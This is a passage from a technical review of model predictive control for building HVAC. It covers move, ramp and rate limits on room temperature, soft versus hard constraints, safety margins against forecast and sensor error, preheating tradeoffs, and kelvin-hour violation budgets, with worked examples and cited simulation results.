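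Burns, Danielson and colleagues (2018), in *Model Predictive Control of Vapor Compression Systems*, used it at Mitsubishi Electric for an air conditioner that serves several rooms. They had to bound the speed of the compressor and also how much that speed could change from one minute to the next. So they let the optimizer choose the change Δu and stored the previous action as an additional state:

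x_u(t) = u(t−1)

u(t) = x_u(t) + Δu(t)

A bound on Δu, the change in the action u from one step to the next, is the move limit, and a bound on u is the usual limit on the action. Limits that depend on a longer history need a larger state. With 15-minute steps, a four-hour window limit adds 16 earlier temperatures to the state, while a token bucket adds one number.

State limits are thus always formally sufficient if the state includes enough of the past. The remaining dispute is over which variables the designer should specify. A band on the current temperature does not restrict how much it has changed over the past hour unless somebody adds that change to the state and bounds it. For example, the learning controllers of Liebeskind and colleagues receive the previous heating level, which is enough for a move limit on heating, but not the previous room temperature, which they would need for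 a rate limit on room temperature.

### A linear program with ramp limits

Dierking and colleagues used temperature bounds and ramp limits in a controller that needs almost no information about the building. In their one-resistor, one-capacitor model of the room, the heating power needed to get from one temperature to the next is

q(k) = (T(k+1) − a·T(k)) / ((1 − a)·R) − w(k)

and it is negative when the room needs cooling. The factor a = e^(−Δt/τ) is the share of a temperature difference that remains after one step, and w(k) combines the effects of weather, sunlight and people. Multiplying each q(k) by the price of energy and adding up the results gives the total cost. The terms with w(k) add the same amount to every plan, so they have no influence on which plan is cheapest, and R only scales the total. What is left is a linear program, an optimization problem in which the cost and the constraints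 are all linear:

minimize c(1)·T(1) + c(2)·T(2) + … + c(K)·T(K)

subject to the temperature bounds and the ramp limits. The program contains no building model and no weather forecast.

The weights c(k) come from the energy prices. A "zeroth-order" version ignores heat storage and uses the expected price π(k) itself. A "first-order" version uses

c(k) = π(k−1) − a·π(k)

with prices counted as negative in the cooling season. To see what this does, take steps of one hour, for which a is 0.894. While electricity costs 14.3 cents per kWh, the weight is −0.143 + 0.894 × 0.143, or −0.015. A negative weight makes high temperatures cheap, so the controller lets the house get as warm as the limits allow. At 5 p.m. the price rises to 21.4 cents, and the weight for that moment is −0.143 + 0.894 × 0.214, or +0.048. The sign has flipped, and the cheapest plan now cools the house shortly before the expensive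 period begins.

The program also has no variable for equipment power. Without ramp limits, it could plan to leave an empty house at 24 °C until its occupants return, then cool it to 21 °C in one time step, however short. Dierking and colleagues used ramp limits to prevent abrupt temperature swings and to help keep the equipment within its capacity. They took their value, 2 °C per hour, from a simulated step test of the house, not from research on comfort.

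A simulation of a week in June used bounds of 19 to 21 °C when people were home and 16 to 24 °C when they were out, from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. With a constant price, the plan lets the house warm to as much as 24 °C, then starts cooling at 2:30 p.m. to be back at 21 °C by 4 p.m. If the house reaches 24 °C, this drop of 3 K in an hour and a half would exceed ASHRAE's two-hour limit of 2.8 K, although nobody is home at the time.

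The results for the week were as follows. The benchmark had an exact model and perfect forecasts.

| | Zeroth-order | First-order | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, constant price | $24.48 | $24.48 | $24.63 |
| Violation, constant price | 0.16 Kh | 0.16 Kh | 0 |
| Cost, price varying by time of day | $20.44 | $18.96 | $18.65 |
| Violation, price varying by time of day | 0.16 Kh | 0.07 Kh | 0 |

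Keeping the thermostat at 21 °C would have cost $25.63 at the constant price and about $21.00 at the varying one. At the constant price, both simple controllers cost slightly less than the benchmark, which found the exact optimum. This was possible only because they let the temperature go slightly outside its bounds.

Dierking and colleagues blamed the violations on imperfect ramp estimates, which matter when the occupants come home. The house's fitted values show how this can happen. With 30 °C outside and 22.5 °C inside, roughly 3.5 kW leaks in and constant heat gains add 2.5 kW, which leaves 13 of the heat pump's 19 kW to cool the house. That lowers the temperature by 1.8 K per hour, before counting sunlight or heat from the walls. A house that starts at 24 °C at 2:30 p.m. would still be about a quarter of a degree too warm at 4 p.m. On a cooler day the same equipment could exceed 2 K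 per hour, so no constant estimate is right for every afternoon.

They also simulated 2,500 combinations of the ramp limit and the time constant. The savings depended little on the time constant and more on the ramp limit, which determines how fast the controller can cool in advance and how early it must begin to recover. Across all combinations, the violation was at most 5.7 Kh for the week, and the cost never exceeded the fixed thermostat's. They suggested adaptive estimates or more cautious occupancy schedules as remedies. They also listed the option of dropping the ramp limits and leaving the equipment's own controller to enforce its capacity.

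The ramp limit in this controller mostly makes up for a missing equipment model. An MPC controller that includes heating power as a variable can keep that power within the equipment's capacity directly, which leaves comfort as the only reason for a rate limit.

### Hard and soft move limits in practice

Limits on the controller's own moves, by contrast, are usually meant to stop it from oscillating. *On the Selection of the Most Appropriate MPC Problem Formulation for Buildings*, by Cigler, Široký and colleagues, draws on four heating seasons with MPC in a building of the Czech Technical University in Prague. The controller set the temperature of the water supplied to the heating system. In February 2012 that temperature began to oscillate, and energy use increased.

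They attributed the swings to the form of the objective. When cost is proportional to energy use, the cheapest plan tends to lie at a corner of what the constraints allow, which often means full power or none. At the next step, a small change in the forecast or the measured temperature can make a different corner the cheapest. Penalizing the square of energy use would give smoother plans, but energy bills do not grow with the square of consumption.

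Hard move limits would suppress the oscillation. Cigler and colleagues objected that a building sometimes needs the full capacity of its heating at once, for example after the Christmas holiday, when it has been cold for days. Their own controller had caused major comfort violations on the first day back. So they used penalties in the objective instead, and compared them in month-long simulations of a two-room office with an imperfect model:

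| Smoothing | Energy (kWh) | Violation (Kh) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,631 | 3.22 |
| Penalty on the square of the input | 1,946 | 3.43 |
| Soft move limit | 2,355 | 4.61 |
| Penalty on curvature | 1,885 | 4.45 |

The soft move limit penalized only moves outside a permitted range. It made the oscillations smaller but did not remove them, probably because moves inside the range were not penalized. The curvature penalty applies to u(k−2) − 2u(k−1) + u(k), which is zero for a steady increase such as 10, 20, 30 and −20 for a reversal such as 10, 20, 10. It therefore discourages reversals directly, and the controller that used it consumed 28% less energy than the version without smoothing. The simulations assumed perfect weather forecasts and covered one small building for one month, so the exact percentages may not apply in other conditions.

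*Model Predictive Control Formulation* (Cupeiro Figueroa, Cigler and Helsen, 2018), a review of building controllers, also recommends soft limits on how fast the delivered energy changes, for the same reason. Cigler worked on both papers, so the review is not independent support.

Hard limits can also contradict each other. *Specify Constraints*, part of the manual for MathWorks' commercial MPC toolbox, describes how this can happen when an operator takes manual control. Suppose the controller must keep a valve at or below 80% and can move it by at most 10 points per step. If somebody opens the valve to 100% by hand and switches the controller back on, the next position must be at most 80% and at least 90%. This is impossible, so the controller reports an error and leaves the valve where it is. If nothing else changes, the valve can stay there indefinitely. MathWorks advises designers to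 soften one of the two limits, and to soften all limits on outcomes.

Burns and colleagues nevertheless used hard limits on both. Their controller sends a cooling command to faster control loops inside the air conditioner, which must settle before the next command arrives a minute later. A hard move limit keeps each change in the command small enough for the loops to settle in time. The team set no bounds on the room temperatures and had the controller track setpoints instead. They also let the building's management system lower the maximum compressor speed at any time. A sudden cut larger than the permitted move could cause the same conflict as the manual valve, unless the controller relaxes one of the limits.

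In a more recent paper from the same laboratory, *A Comparison of MPC Architectures for a Heat Pump*, Bortoff, Quah and Rawlings (2026) kept hard bounds on compressor speed, fan speed and valve position. In one of their two MPC designs, they used state augmentation to penalize changes in these inputs but did not bound those changes.

A soft limit needs a weight, and a good weight for one building may be wrong for another. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) measured this for comfort bands in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* A soft band matches a hard one once its weight exceeds the shadow price, which is the extra cost of meeting the requirement slightly more strictly. The best weight on 30 training scenarios was 0.2% better than a hard constraint there, but 3.9% worse on 48 new buildings. They did not test limits on change, but the mathematics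 is the same for any linear penalty, so a soft rate or move limit probably has this problem too.

### Ramped and stepped setpoints

Utilities lower thermostat setpoints for a few hours to reduce peak demand, either in one step or gradually. Fournier and colleagues compared the two methods in a pair of nearly identical houses in Shawinigan, Quebec, with an electric heater and a thermostat in every room. The peak periods were 6 to 9 a.m. and 4 to 8 p.m.

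In one house, the setpoint dropped from 21 to 19 °C at the start of the peak and jumped back at the end. In the other, it rose to 22 °C over an hour, stayed there for an hour, and then fell gradually to 20 °C during the first half of the peak. After the peak, it returned to 21 °C over an hour. The morning drop was 2 K in an hour and a half, about 1.3 K per hour. The basements followed the same profiles 2 K lower, and the houses swapped strategies during the three-day test.

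The stepped setpoint reduced demand more. On the coldest day it cut average demand by 2.9 kW during the morning peak and 3.0 kW during the afternoon peak, compared with 2.1 and 2.4 kW for the ramps. Most of the difference came from the start of each peak, when the heaters in the stepped house switched off for almost an hour. But when the setpoint jumped back, that house drew up to 11.6 kW, which could create a new peak if many houses did it together. With the ramps, demand rose gradually after the peak.

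The stepped house broke the ASHRAE limits for 15 and 30 minutes almost every time, except in the kitchen, where it did so only after the afternoon peak. The stepped house also had larger differences in air temperature between floor and head height, because a heater at full power sends up a strong stream of warm air. The ramps reduced these differences in most rooms, but less clearly in a basement room.

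This is good evidence that ramped setpoints slow the change in room temperature and smooth the demand for power. It is weaker evidence about comfort because nobody lived in the houses and Fournier and colleagues judged comfort only by the standard. Given what Favero and colleagues found about the standard, the number of broken limits may not match the number of complaints. The houses also differed in more than the speed of change. The ramped house was preheated and stayed within 1 K of the normal setpoint, while the stepped house went 2 K below it. A 2 K ramp without preheating would have isolated the effect of speed better.

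### What recent controllers limit

Limits on how fast the room temperature changes seem to be rare in published building MPC, although no review appears to have counted them. Apart from the linear program of Dierking and colleagues, recent designs mostly specify a temperature band, either as a hard limit or with a penalty for leaving it. Examples include the designs of Liebeskind and colleagues, Shi and Jones, and Chen and colleagues.

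When designers do restrict change, they usually restrict changes in how the equipment operates. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) combines a comfort band with ramp-rate constraints meant to avoid rapid fluctuations in HVAC operation. The controller in *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026) has a comfort range and a smoothing penalty on the heating signal.

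Zanetti, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control*, took a similar approach in a real office building in Berkeley, California, which their controller operated for 104 days between 2020 and 2025. They combined soft temperature bounds and a term that discourages oscillation with hard limits on supply-air temperature and minimum outdoor airflow. In the last summer test, the controller ran mostly unattended and drew no complaints from occupants. Soft bounds and a term against oscillation may be enough in a building like this one, whose structure stores a lot of heat, but a lack of complaints is a coarse measure of comfort.

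The available tools may contribute to the pattern. The MathWorks toolbox has built-in bounds on inputs, outputs and the change in inputs, but its single-variable bounds don't include one on the change in outputs. A designer who wants to limit how fast a room warms has to add the change in temperature between time steps as an extra output.

Benchmarks give designers little reason to limit rates of change. In the 2026 Smart Buildings Challenge, which Chen and colleagues used for their tests, a controller adjusts ventilation and heating every five minutes in buildings it has not seen before. Comfort counts for 60% of the score, energy cost for 20% and carbon emissions for 20%. The comfort part depends only on how far each occupied zone is outside its comfort band. A controller that swings a room from one edge of the band to the other every hour therefore gets the same score as one that keeps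 it steady, if their energy costs and emissions are equal.

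## What forecast error does to state limits and rate limits

In winter, the plan that keeps a room between 21 and 25 °C with the least energy usually holds it at exactly 21 °C, because a warmer room loses more heat. With 7 °C outside, a room at 22 °C loses 7% more than one at 21 °C. But the weather, the occupants and the building never behave quite as predicted. If the room is as likely to turn out colder than planned as warmer, it will be too cold in about half of the time steps planned at 21 °C.

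Shi, Salzmann and Jones (2026), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control*, measured this in simulations of a house, a school and an office floor during two weeks of peak heating demand. The lower temperature bound was 21 °C in occupied periods and 18 °C otherwise. Without a safety margin, their predictive controller broke the bound in 18 to 21% of all steps. The school and the office were occupied for 60 of the 168 hours in a week, so violations in half of the occupied hours would come to 18% of all steps. That is close to the measured rate, although some of the violations may have been of the 18 °C bound at night. The buildings' default controllers aimed for 21.2 or 22 °C when people were present, which uses more energy but leaves some room for error.

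### How large a safety margin has to be

A safety margin gives the planner a stricter bound than the real one. If the plan must stay above 21 °C plus a margin m, the room gets too cold only when it turns out more than m colder than planned. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the margin that limits the probability of this to α is

m = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − α)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For α = 5%, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645.

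For a realistic σ, we can use the root-mean-square error of Liebeskind and colleagues' building model, which was 0.25 K over two weeks of data that they had not used to fit it. The 5% margin is then 1.645 × 0.25, or 0.41 K, so the planner should aim for 21.41 °C. With 7 °C outside, the margin adds 2.9% to the heat loss.

At lower risk levels, the margin must be larger, and it depends more on the shape of the error distribution. The last column of the table is for a Laplace distribution, which has the same standard deviation but more very small and very large errors. Shi and Jones used this distribution to simulate errors in solar forecasts.

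| Risk of violation when the plan is on the tightened bound | Margin, normal errors (K) | Margin, Laplace errors (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.10 |

At 5%, a designer who wrongly assumes normal errors gets the right margin anyway. At 0.1%, the margin is 30% too small.

The 0.25 K also excludes forecast error, because the model received the actual weather and heat gains. If forecasts add an independent error of the same size, σ rises to 0.35 K and the 5% margin to 0.58 K.

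This requirement is a chance constraint, the control engineering term for a requirement that a limit hold with at least a given probability. It usually applies to each step separately. If errors are independent and the plan stays on the tightened bound, a 5% risk at each of a day's 96 15-minute steps makes at least one violation a day almost certain. A designer can keep the risk for the whole day below 5% by allowing each step only 1/96 of that risk, which doubles the margin to 0.82 K. That margin is larger than necessary when errors persist from step to step, because the violations then fall on fewer days.

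Margins also grow with the distance the planner looks ahead. Oldewurtel, Parisio and colleagues (2012), in *Use of model predictive control and weather forecasts*, derived the margin for normally distributed disturbances. With one disturbance per step, it is

m(t) = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) · √(W₀² + W₁² + … + W²ₜ₋₁)

where Wₖ is how strongly a disturbance at step k, scaled to a standard deviation of one, changes the temperature at step t. In a room with a time constant of 8.96 hours, 89% of a temperature error is still there an hour later. If every hour adds an independent error of 0.25 K, the 5% margin rises from 0.41 K for the first hour to 0.92 K for a day ahead.

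Oldewurtel and colleagues objected that such margins can keep the temperature very far from its bounds and waste energy, because the formula doesn't account for the controller's ability to react later. They made each planned action depend on the forecast errors observed by then. For instance, the plan for 18:00 can include more heating if the afternoon turns out colder than forecast. Because the plan allows for that correction, it needs a smaller margin now.

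### Scenarios and conformal margins

Errors in weather and occupancy forecasts may not be normally distributed. *A Scenario-based Predictive Control Approach to Building HVAC Management Systems* (Parisio et al., 2013) describes a heating and ventilation controller that accounts for uncertainty in both without assuming normal errors. In a scenario method, the planner draws many possible sequences of weather and occupancy, then looks for one plan that respects the limits in all of them. Adding scenarios makes the plan safer but usually more expensive.

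Conformal prediction sets the margin from past errors. Shi and colleagues first ran each simulated building for a week with a simple on-off controller. At every 15-minute step, they compared the temperatures their model predicted with those that followed, which gave a list of absolute errors for each number of steps ahead. For a 5% margin, they sorted each list and took the value that 95% of its errors did not exceed, such as the 95th smallest of 100 errors.

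Because the method uses absolute errors, the 5% covers errors in both directions. If cold and warm errors are equally common, the room is too cold in only about 2.5% of the steps spent at the tightened bound. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 K, the margin would be 0.49 K, compared with 0.41 K if the 5% covered only cold errors. The method also needs enough data to estimate the chosen risk level. A week contains 672 steps of 15 minutes, too few to estimate an error that occurs once in a thousand steps.

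The guarantee holds only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) cautions that predictions over time can easily violate this assumption. For example, errors from a mild week in October may say little about a cold week in January. Adaptive methods respond by changing the margin during operation. Shi and colleagues used the rule

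α(t) = α(t−1) + η·(α − v(t))

where α is the target, v(t) is 1 if the room is outside its bounds at step t and 0 otherwise, and α(t) is the risk level for the next margin. With a 5% target and their η of 0.5, one violation lowers α(t) by 0.475, while each step without a violation raises it by 0.025. It therefore takes 19 clean steps, almost five hours, to make up for one violation. If α(t) falls to zero, the building's default controller takes over.

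Two related methods cover longer periods. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (Vogel, Carron and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal prediction to whole error trajectories, so that the stated probability covers all the steps together. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) calculated a separate margin for each step of the plan. In a stress test on a simulated home, these margins cut an MPC controller's violations by 99.4% and eliminated those of two learned policies.

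Xu and colleagues also found that the margins could use up the whole band as the horizon grew. A 4 K band leaves the planner no permitted temperature once the margin on each side reaches 2 K. Models trained to predict many steps ahead reduced the problem because their smaller errors needed smaller margins.

### Tests with imperfect forecasts

Oldewurtel and colleagues tested their controllers with archived forecasts from the Swiss weather service. They simulated single rooms or zones for a whole year at sites in Switzerland, France and Austria, with hourly steps and a 24-hour horizon. They used a benchmark for acceptable discomfort of 70 kelvin-hours (Kh) a year, based on a European standard. Plain MPC, which treated the forecasts as exact, exceeded this benchmark by more than the conventional rule-based controller did. MPC with chance constraints kept violations below 70 Kh in all six cases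 they examined, and used a similar amount of energy to plain MPC or less.

The chance-constrained controller also produced much smaller daily temperature swings than the rule-based one, even without a rate limit. To test the value of the forecasts, the team replaced them with a repeat of the previous day's weather. Energy use rose in all six cases, but violations became clearly worse in only two. For all of these results, the team assumed that the controller knew exactly when people would be present.

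In the more recent simulations by Shi and colleagues, the adaptive conformal margins were cheap:

| Building | Violations without a margin | Violations with a 5% target | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 19.9% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| School | 20.8% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Office floor | 18.0% | 4.8% | 3.7% |

The percentages measure how often the room was outside its bounds, but not how far. At the 5% target, the violation was 0.03 Kh in the house and 0.88 Kh in the school, although violations were nearly as frequent in one as in the other. Errors in these simulations came from the model and from noise added to the temperature readings.

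Shi and colleagues then ran the controller in an occupied university building in Lausanne with live weather forecasts. In comparable summer weather, the violation rate was 5.0% with a 5% target and 8.3% with a 10% target. The building's default controller had no violations, but it used 2.10 kWh per hour, compared with 1.67 and 1.59 for the predictive controller. The default controller cooled to 23 °C, 2 K below the upper bound, which in effect gave it a very large margin. Each comparison covers only four to six days, so it provides little evidence about rare weather.

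*Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five controllers over a full year with degraded forecasts, in a simulated home in Wellington, New Zealand. The home had a heat pump, solar panels, a battery and an electric car. Only a rule-based controller and the paper's own learned controller charged the car enough every day and met the chance constraints for both comfort and charging. Over the year, the learned controller cost 8.6% less than the rule-based one and had 69% fewer hours of comfort violation. It includes a separate guard that checks the measured temperature at every step and corrects the heating where the equipment allows.

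Yuan and colleagues also wanted protection against a wrong error distribution. They required the chance constraint to hold for every distribution within a distance ε of the one they had fitted to travel data. They proved that this is the case if the expected total violation is below its budget by at least

ε·L + B/√η

where L measures how strongly the violation depends on the uncertain travel times and distances, B is half the range of possible totals, and η is the permitted probability of exceeding the budget. The second term is very conservative. For η = 5% it is 4.5 times B, more than twice the whole range, so the condition can hold only if the budget is larger than any possible violation. During training, the team estimated the spread from observed violations instead. That makes the method usable, but its protection then depends on how good the estimate is.

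There are other remedies besides safety margins. Shi and Jones, for example, kept accumulated violation close to a preset budget in most tests with larger forecast errors.

### Errors in a rate of change

A rate limit responds differently to the same errors. If e(k) is the difference between the actual and the predicted room temperature at step k, the error in the predicted rate is

(e(k) − e(k−1)) / Δt

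and a constant error cancels. If the prediction is always 0.5 K too warm, a plan that stays at 21 °C produces a room at 20.5 °C, which breaks the band all day. A planned rise of 2 K per hour is still a rise of 2 K per hour.

A constant error in the weather forecast has a small, temporary effect on a room's rate of temperature change but a large, lasting effect on its temperature. Suppose the outdoor temperature is always 2 K lower than forecast and the controller follows its plan without measuring again. In a room with a time constant of 8.96 hours, the rate is at first wrong by 0.22 K per hour, and this error fades as the room approaches its new equilibrium. Meanwhile, the temperature error grows to 0.7 K after four hours and 1.9 K after a day.

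Bias can cause most of the harm from bad forecasts. Grant and Gehbauer (2022) simulated predictive control of dynamic facades and found that imperfect forecasts raised electricity cost by 13.3% and a glare index by 41.5%. After they corrected the bias, the increases fell to 0.0% and 3.0%. This result may not apply to heating, and Grant and Gehbauer noted that practical correction methods still need work.

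For random errors with standard deviation σ, the result depends on ρ, the correlation between one step's error and the next. The variance of the difference between two such errors is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the standard deviation of the rate error is

σ · √(2(1 − ρ)) / Δt

Weather forecast errors tend to persist, which makes ρ large. *Quantifying and simulating the weather forecast uncertainty for advanced building control* (Zheng, Zabala and colleagues, 2025) models errors in outdoor temperature and sunlight forecasts for four cities. In its model, each error is a fraction of the previous one plus a random change. Shi and Jones used this method for outdoor temperature with correlations of 0.92 and 0.95. Their settings imply that the error has a long-run standard deviation of 1.0 or 2.2 K, respectively, but changes by only about 0.4 or 0.7 K from one forecast step to the next. In general, a change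 over some period is easier to predict than a level if the forecast errors at the start and end of that period have a correlation above 0.5.

Sensor noise is the opposite case, because the error in one reading is usually independent of the error in the next. Shi and Jones simulated noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 K. At 0.3 K, the rate calculated from two readings 15 minutes apart has a standard error of 0.3 × √2 / 0.25, or 1.7 K per hour. For readings an hour apart, the standard error falls to 0.42 K per hour. If the true temperature is constant, readings 15 minutes apart will appear to break a limit of 2 K per hour about 24% of the time, while readings an hour apart will almost never do so.

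The next table gives the margins that three kinds of error require for a 5% risk. The margin for the constant offset removes that offset.

| Error | State limit (K) | Rate limit over 15 minutes (K per hour) | Rate limit over 1 hour (K per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset of 0.5 K | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow random error, σ = 0.25 K, 15-minute correlation 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Independent noise, σ = 0.3 K | 0.49 | 2.8 | 0.70 |

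If the noise is independent, the 15-minute margin is larger than a limit of 2 K per hour, so no measured change would be acceptable. The designer can buy a better sensor, average several readings or measure the change over a longer period, but the last two delay the detection of a fast swing. This is a practical reason to prefer window limits, which can allow more change per hour over short periods, where noise matters most.

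An optimizer can also plan right up to a rate limit. If it is cheapest to leave a room cold for as long as possible, the plan later warms the room at the fastest permitted rate. If forecast errors are symmetric and the plan has no margin, the room will warm too fast in about half of the time steps planned at that rate. This problem is confined to ramps, whereas a plan can stay at a temperature limit all day.

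### Preheating when people arrive early

Forecasts of when people will be home can also be wrong, and a rate limit makes an error matter more or less depending on the error's size. Preheating is clearly useful. Liebeskind and colleagues ran a conventional controller that did not know when the bounds would change, and about half of its violation (29.3 of 59.1 Kh) occurred in the two hours after a change.

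A room is at 16 °C and has to be at 21 °C when its occupants come home at 20:00. With a limit of 2 K per hour, heating takes 2.5 hours and has to begin by 17:30. With a limit of 4 K per hour, it takes 1.25 hours and can wait until 18:45. A controller that minimizes energy will wait as long as it can in both cases.

If the occupants arrive an hour early, the slower ramp has brought the room to 19 °C, which is 2 K too cold. The shortfall shrinks to zero over the next hour, so the violation is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1 Kh. The faster ramp has only reached 17 °C, so the shortfall starts at 4 K and the violation is 2 Kh.

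If they arrive unannounced, before heating has begun, both rooms are 5 K too cold. The room that heats at 2 K per hour takes 2.5 hours to recover, and the violation is 6.25 Kh. The room that heats at 4 K per hour takes half as long, and the violation is 3.1 Kh.

| Rate limit | One hour early | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 K per hour | 2 K, 1 Kh | 5 K, 6.25 Kh |
| 4 K per hour | 4 K, 2 Kh | 5 K, 3.1 Kh |

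A tighter rate limit thus helps with small timing errors, because it forces the controller to start sooner, but hurts with surprises, because it slows the recovery. For a rate limit r and a temperature gap D, the violation when people arrive h hours early is r·h²/2 if heating has begun and D²/(2r) if it has not. Lowering r therefore reduces the first violation and increases the second. In this example, the slower ramp is better for people who arrive up to about 1 hour and 46 minutes early, and the faster one is better beyond that.

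Which limit is better depends on how often each error happens. If every mistimed arrival were either an hour early or a complete surprise, the faster limit would give less violation once surprises exceeded about 24% of mistimed arrivals. It would also save energy, because the slower ramp keeps the room warm for longer before anyone is there. The difference is about 1.5 kWh of heat per ramp in a house with the same thermal resistance as the one in West Lafayette.

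The comparison assumes that the equipment can reach both rates. In the West Lafayette house, warming by 4 K per hour would take 28 kW, not counting heat loss. If the heating system cannot supply that much, raising the limit from 2 to 4 K per hour changes little, and a planner that ignores the equipment's capacity will start heating too late.

### When the two limits conflict

An unannounced arrival also makes it impossible to satisfy both limits. The band requires 21 °C immediately, but a limit of 2 K per hour lets the room warm from 16 °C to at most 16.5 °C in the next 15 minutes. If both limits are hard, the solver finds no plan, even though someone is cold and the room clearly needs heating.

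If the schedule is known, the planner can avoid this conflict by looking far enough ahead. To meet both limits, the room must be at least 17 °C two hours before the occupants arrive and at least 19 °C one hour before. The planning horizon therefore has to be at least 2.5 hours. In the Lausanne building, Shi and colleagues could plan only six hours ahead because their 15-minute weather forecasts ended there. A 5 K rise fits into six hours only if the rate limit is at least 0.83 K per hour.

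Safety margins make conflicts more likely. If the designer reserves 0.5 K per hour of the 2 K per hour limit for errors, the planner can use only 1.5 K per hour, and the same rise takes 3.3 hours.

Outside events cause some rate violations. During a field test by Shi and Jones in a Swiss home, an occupant opened a window and the temperature briefly dropped. A controller cannot undo such a drop, and a fast recovery may break the rate limit again in the other direction. ASHRAE avoids part of the problem by applying its limits only to changes that the occupants do not control. A designer could similarly exclude changes that the equipment did not cause, but the controller would then need a way to identify those changes.

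Liebeskind and colleagues pointed out that a designer has to define separately what a hard-constrained controller does in such cases. With soft limits, the weights determine what the controller does, and Oldewurtel and colleagues described choosing them so that the controller violates the least important limit first.

Weights do not always produce a fixed ranking, however. Suppose the controller pays w_s for each kelvin-hour below the band and w_r for each kelvin by which the room warms beyond what the rate limit allows. When the room is s kelvins too cold and warms at speed v, above the limit r, the cost of warming it by one more kelvin is

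w_r + (w_s·s − w_r·r) / v

if energy costs are small enough to ignore. Higher speed lowers this cost only if s is greater than r·w_r/w_s. With a limit of 2 K per hour and equal weights, the controller heats at full power until the room is 2 K below the band, then slows to the limit. The band outranks the rate limit for large gaps, and the rate limit outranks the band for small ones. That may be a sensible compromise, but a designer who only set two weights might not expect it.

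To enforce a strict order of priority, the controller can instead run several optimizations at each step. It first finds the smallest possible violation of the most important limit, then holds that violation at its minimum while it minimizes the violation of the next limit, and minimizes energy last. A building controller with 15-minute steps usually has time for this.

When an occupied room is too cold, keeping to the temperature band should probably take priority over the rate limit. Favero and colleagues found the ASHRAE limits stricter than necessary for warming, so a fast recovery is unlikely to bother people much. The controller could then use 2 K per hour for planned ramps and 4 K per hour whenever an occupied room is below its band. People who arrive an hour early would still find the room 2 K too cold, but the violation would fall to 0.5 Kh. For unannounced arrivals, it would be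 3.1 Kh. This does at least as well as either fixed limit in both cases. The choice is harder for cooling an overheated room, because Favero and colleagues found the same limits too loose for cooling, though only with people who had started from a comfortable temperature.

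## Limits on accumulated violation

Forecast errors will sometimes push a room outside its band even when the controller keeps a safety margin, so the designer has to decide how much total violation to accept, which depends on how the designer measures it. Suppose an occupied room should stay above 21 °C. In one week it spends an hour at 16 °C, and in another, ten hours at 20.5 °C.

| | One hour at 16 °C | Ten hours at 20.5 °C |
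|---|---|---|
| 15-minute steps outside the band | 4 | 40 |
| Share of the week | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Kelvin-hours (Kh) | 5 | 5 |
| Squared violation (K²h) | 25 | 2.5 |

A 5% limit on the violation rate, the share of time steps outside the band, allows the hour at 16 °C but not the ten hours at 20.5 °C. The two weeks are equal in kelvin-hours. Squaring the violation at each time step before summing makes the hour at 16 °C count ten times as much as the ten hours at 20.5 °C, which is probably closer to how people feel. Favero and colleagues found that each further kelvin of cooling multiplied the rate of complaints by 2.6, so discomfort seems to grow faster than the temperature gap.

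### A Kelvin-hour budget, step by step

Shi and Jones built a controller around the second of these measures. Before the controller starts, the user chooses a budget α, the average violation to allow per 15-minute step. A budget of 0.005 Kh per step allows an average of 0.02 K outside the band, or 3.4 Kh a week.

At every step, the controller measures the violation v(t), which is the number of kelvins outside the band times the step length Δt. It then updates a running account:

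B(t) = B(t−1) + K·(α − v(t))

The account starts at zero, and the gain K is 0.25. It grows when the violation is below budget and shrinks when the violation is above it. Next, the controller shifts both temperature bounds outward by

B(t)/Δt − ε

where ε is a safety margin based on past prediction errors. A negative shift tightens the band. The shift can never go below −ε or above a cap, which was 1 K in the simulations, so a band of 21 to 25 °C can widen to 20 to 26 °C at most. Finally, the controller plans with the shifted bounds, which are soft, with a penalty on the square of any further violation.

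With 15-minute steps, Δt is 0.25 hours and cancels the gain, so each unused kelvin-hour moves the bounds outward by 1 K. Suppose the budget is 0.02 Kh per step, the margin is 0.4 K and the account is empty at 07:00, when everyone leaves. The lower bound falls to 16 °C until 20:00, so the room stays within the band for 52 steps and the account grows to 1.04 Kh. When people come home, the planner aims for 20.36 °C instead of 21.4 °C. If the room follows the plan exactly, it warms to 20.74 °C after an hour and 20.86 °C after two, then settles at 20.92 °C, where the violation in each step equals the budget.

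Judging from the update rule, the controller thus accumulates violation budget while the house is empty and uses it when people return. This matters for comfort because the violation is largest just after they arrive. Updating the account only when the house is occupied would avoid this.

Exceeding the allowed violation has a weaker effect. In the previous section, an unannounced arrival caused 6.25 Kh of violation with a rate limit of 2 K per hour. At 0.005 Kh per step, the account would need 13 days without violation to recover. The controller would keep its full safety margin during that time, but the rule does not let it tighten the band further.

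### Tests of the budget controller

Shi and Jones tested the controller in BOPTEST, a public collection of detailed building simulations for comparing controllers. They simulated the Brussels house for two weeks around its day of highest heating demand, and repeated each test 20 times with different sensor noise and forecast errors. With a budget of 0.005 Kh per step, the controller used 31.9% less energy and caused 36.2% less violation than the house's default controller.

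Most of the energy saving probably did not come from the budget. Raising the budget tenfold, to 0.05 Kh per step, increased the saving only to 35.7%. The default controller heated the empty house to 20.5 °C, while the predictive controller could let it cool toward 16 °C. An ordinary soft-constrained MPC saved about as much.

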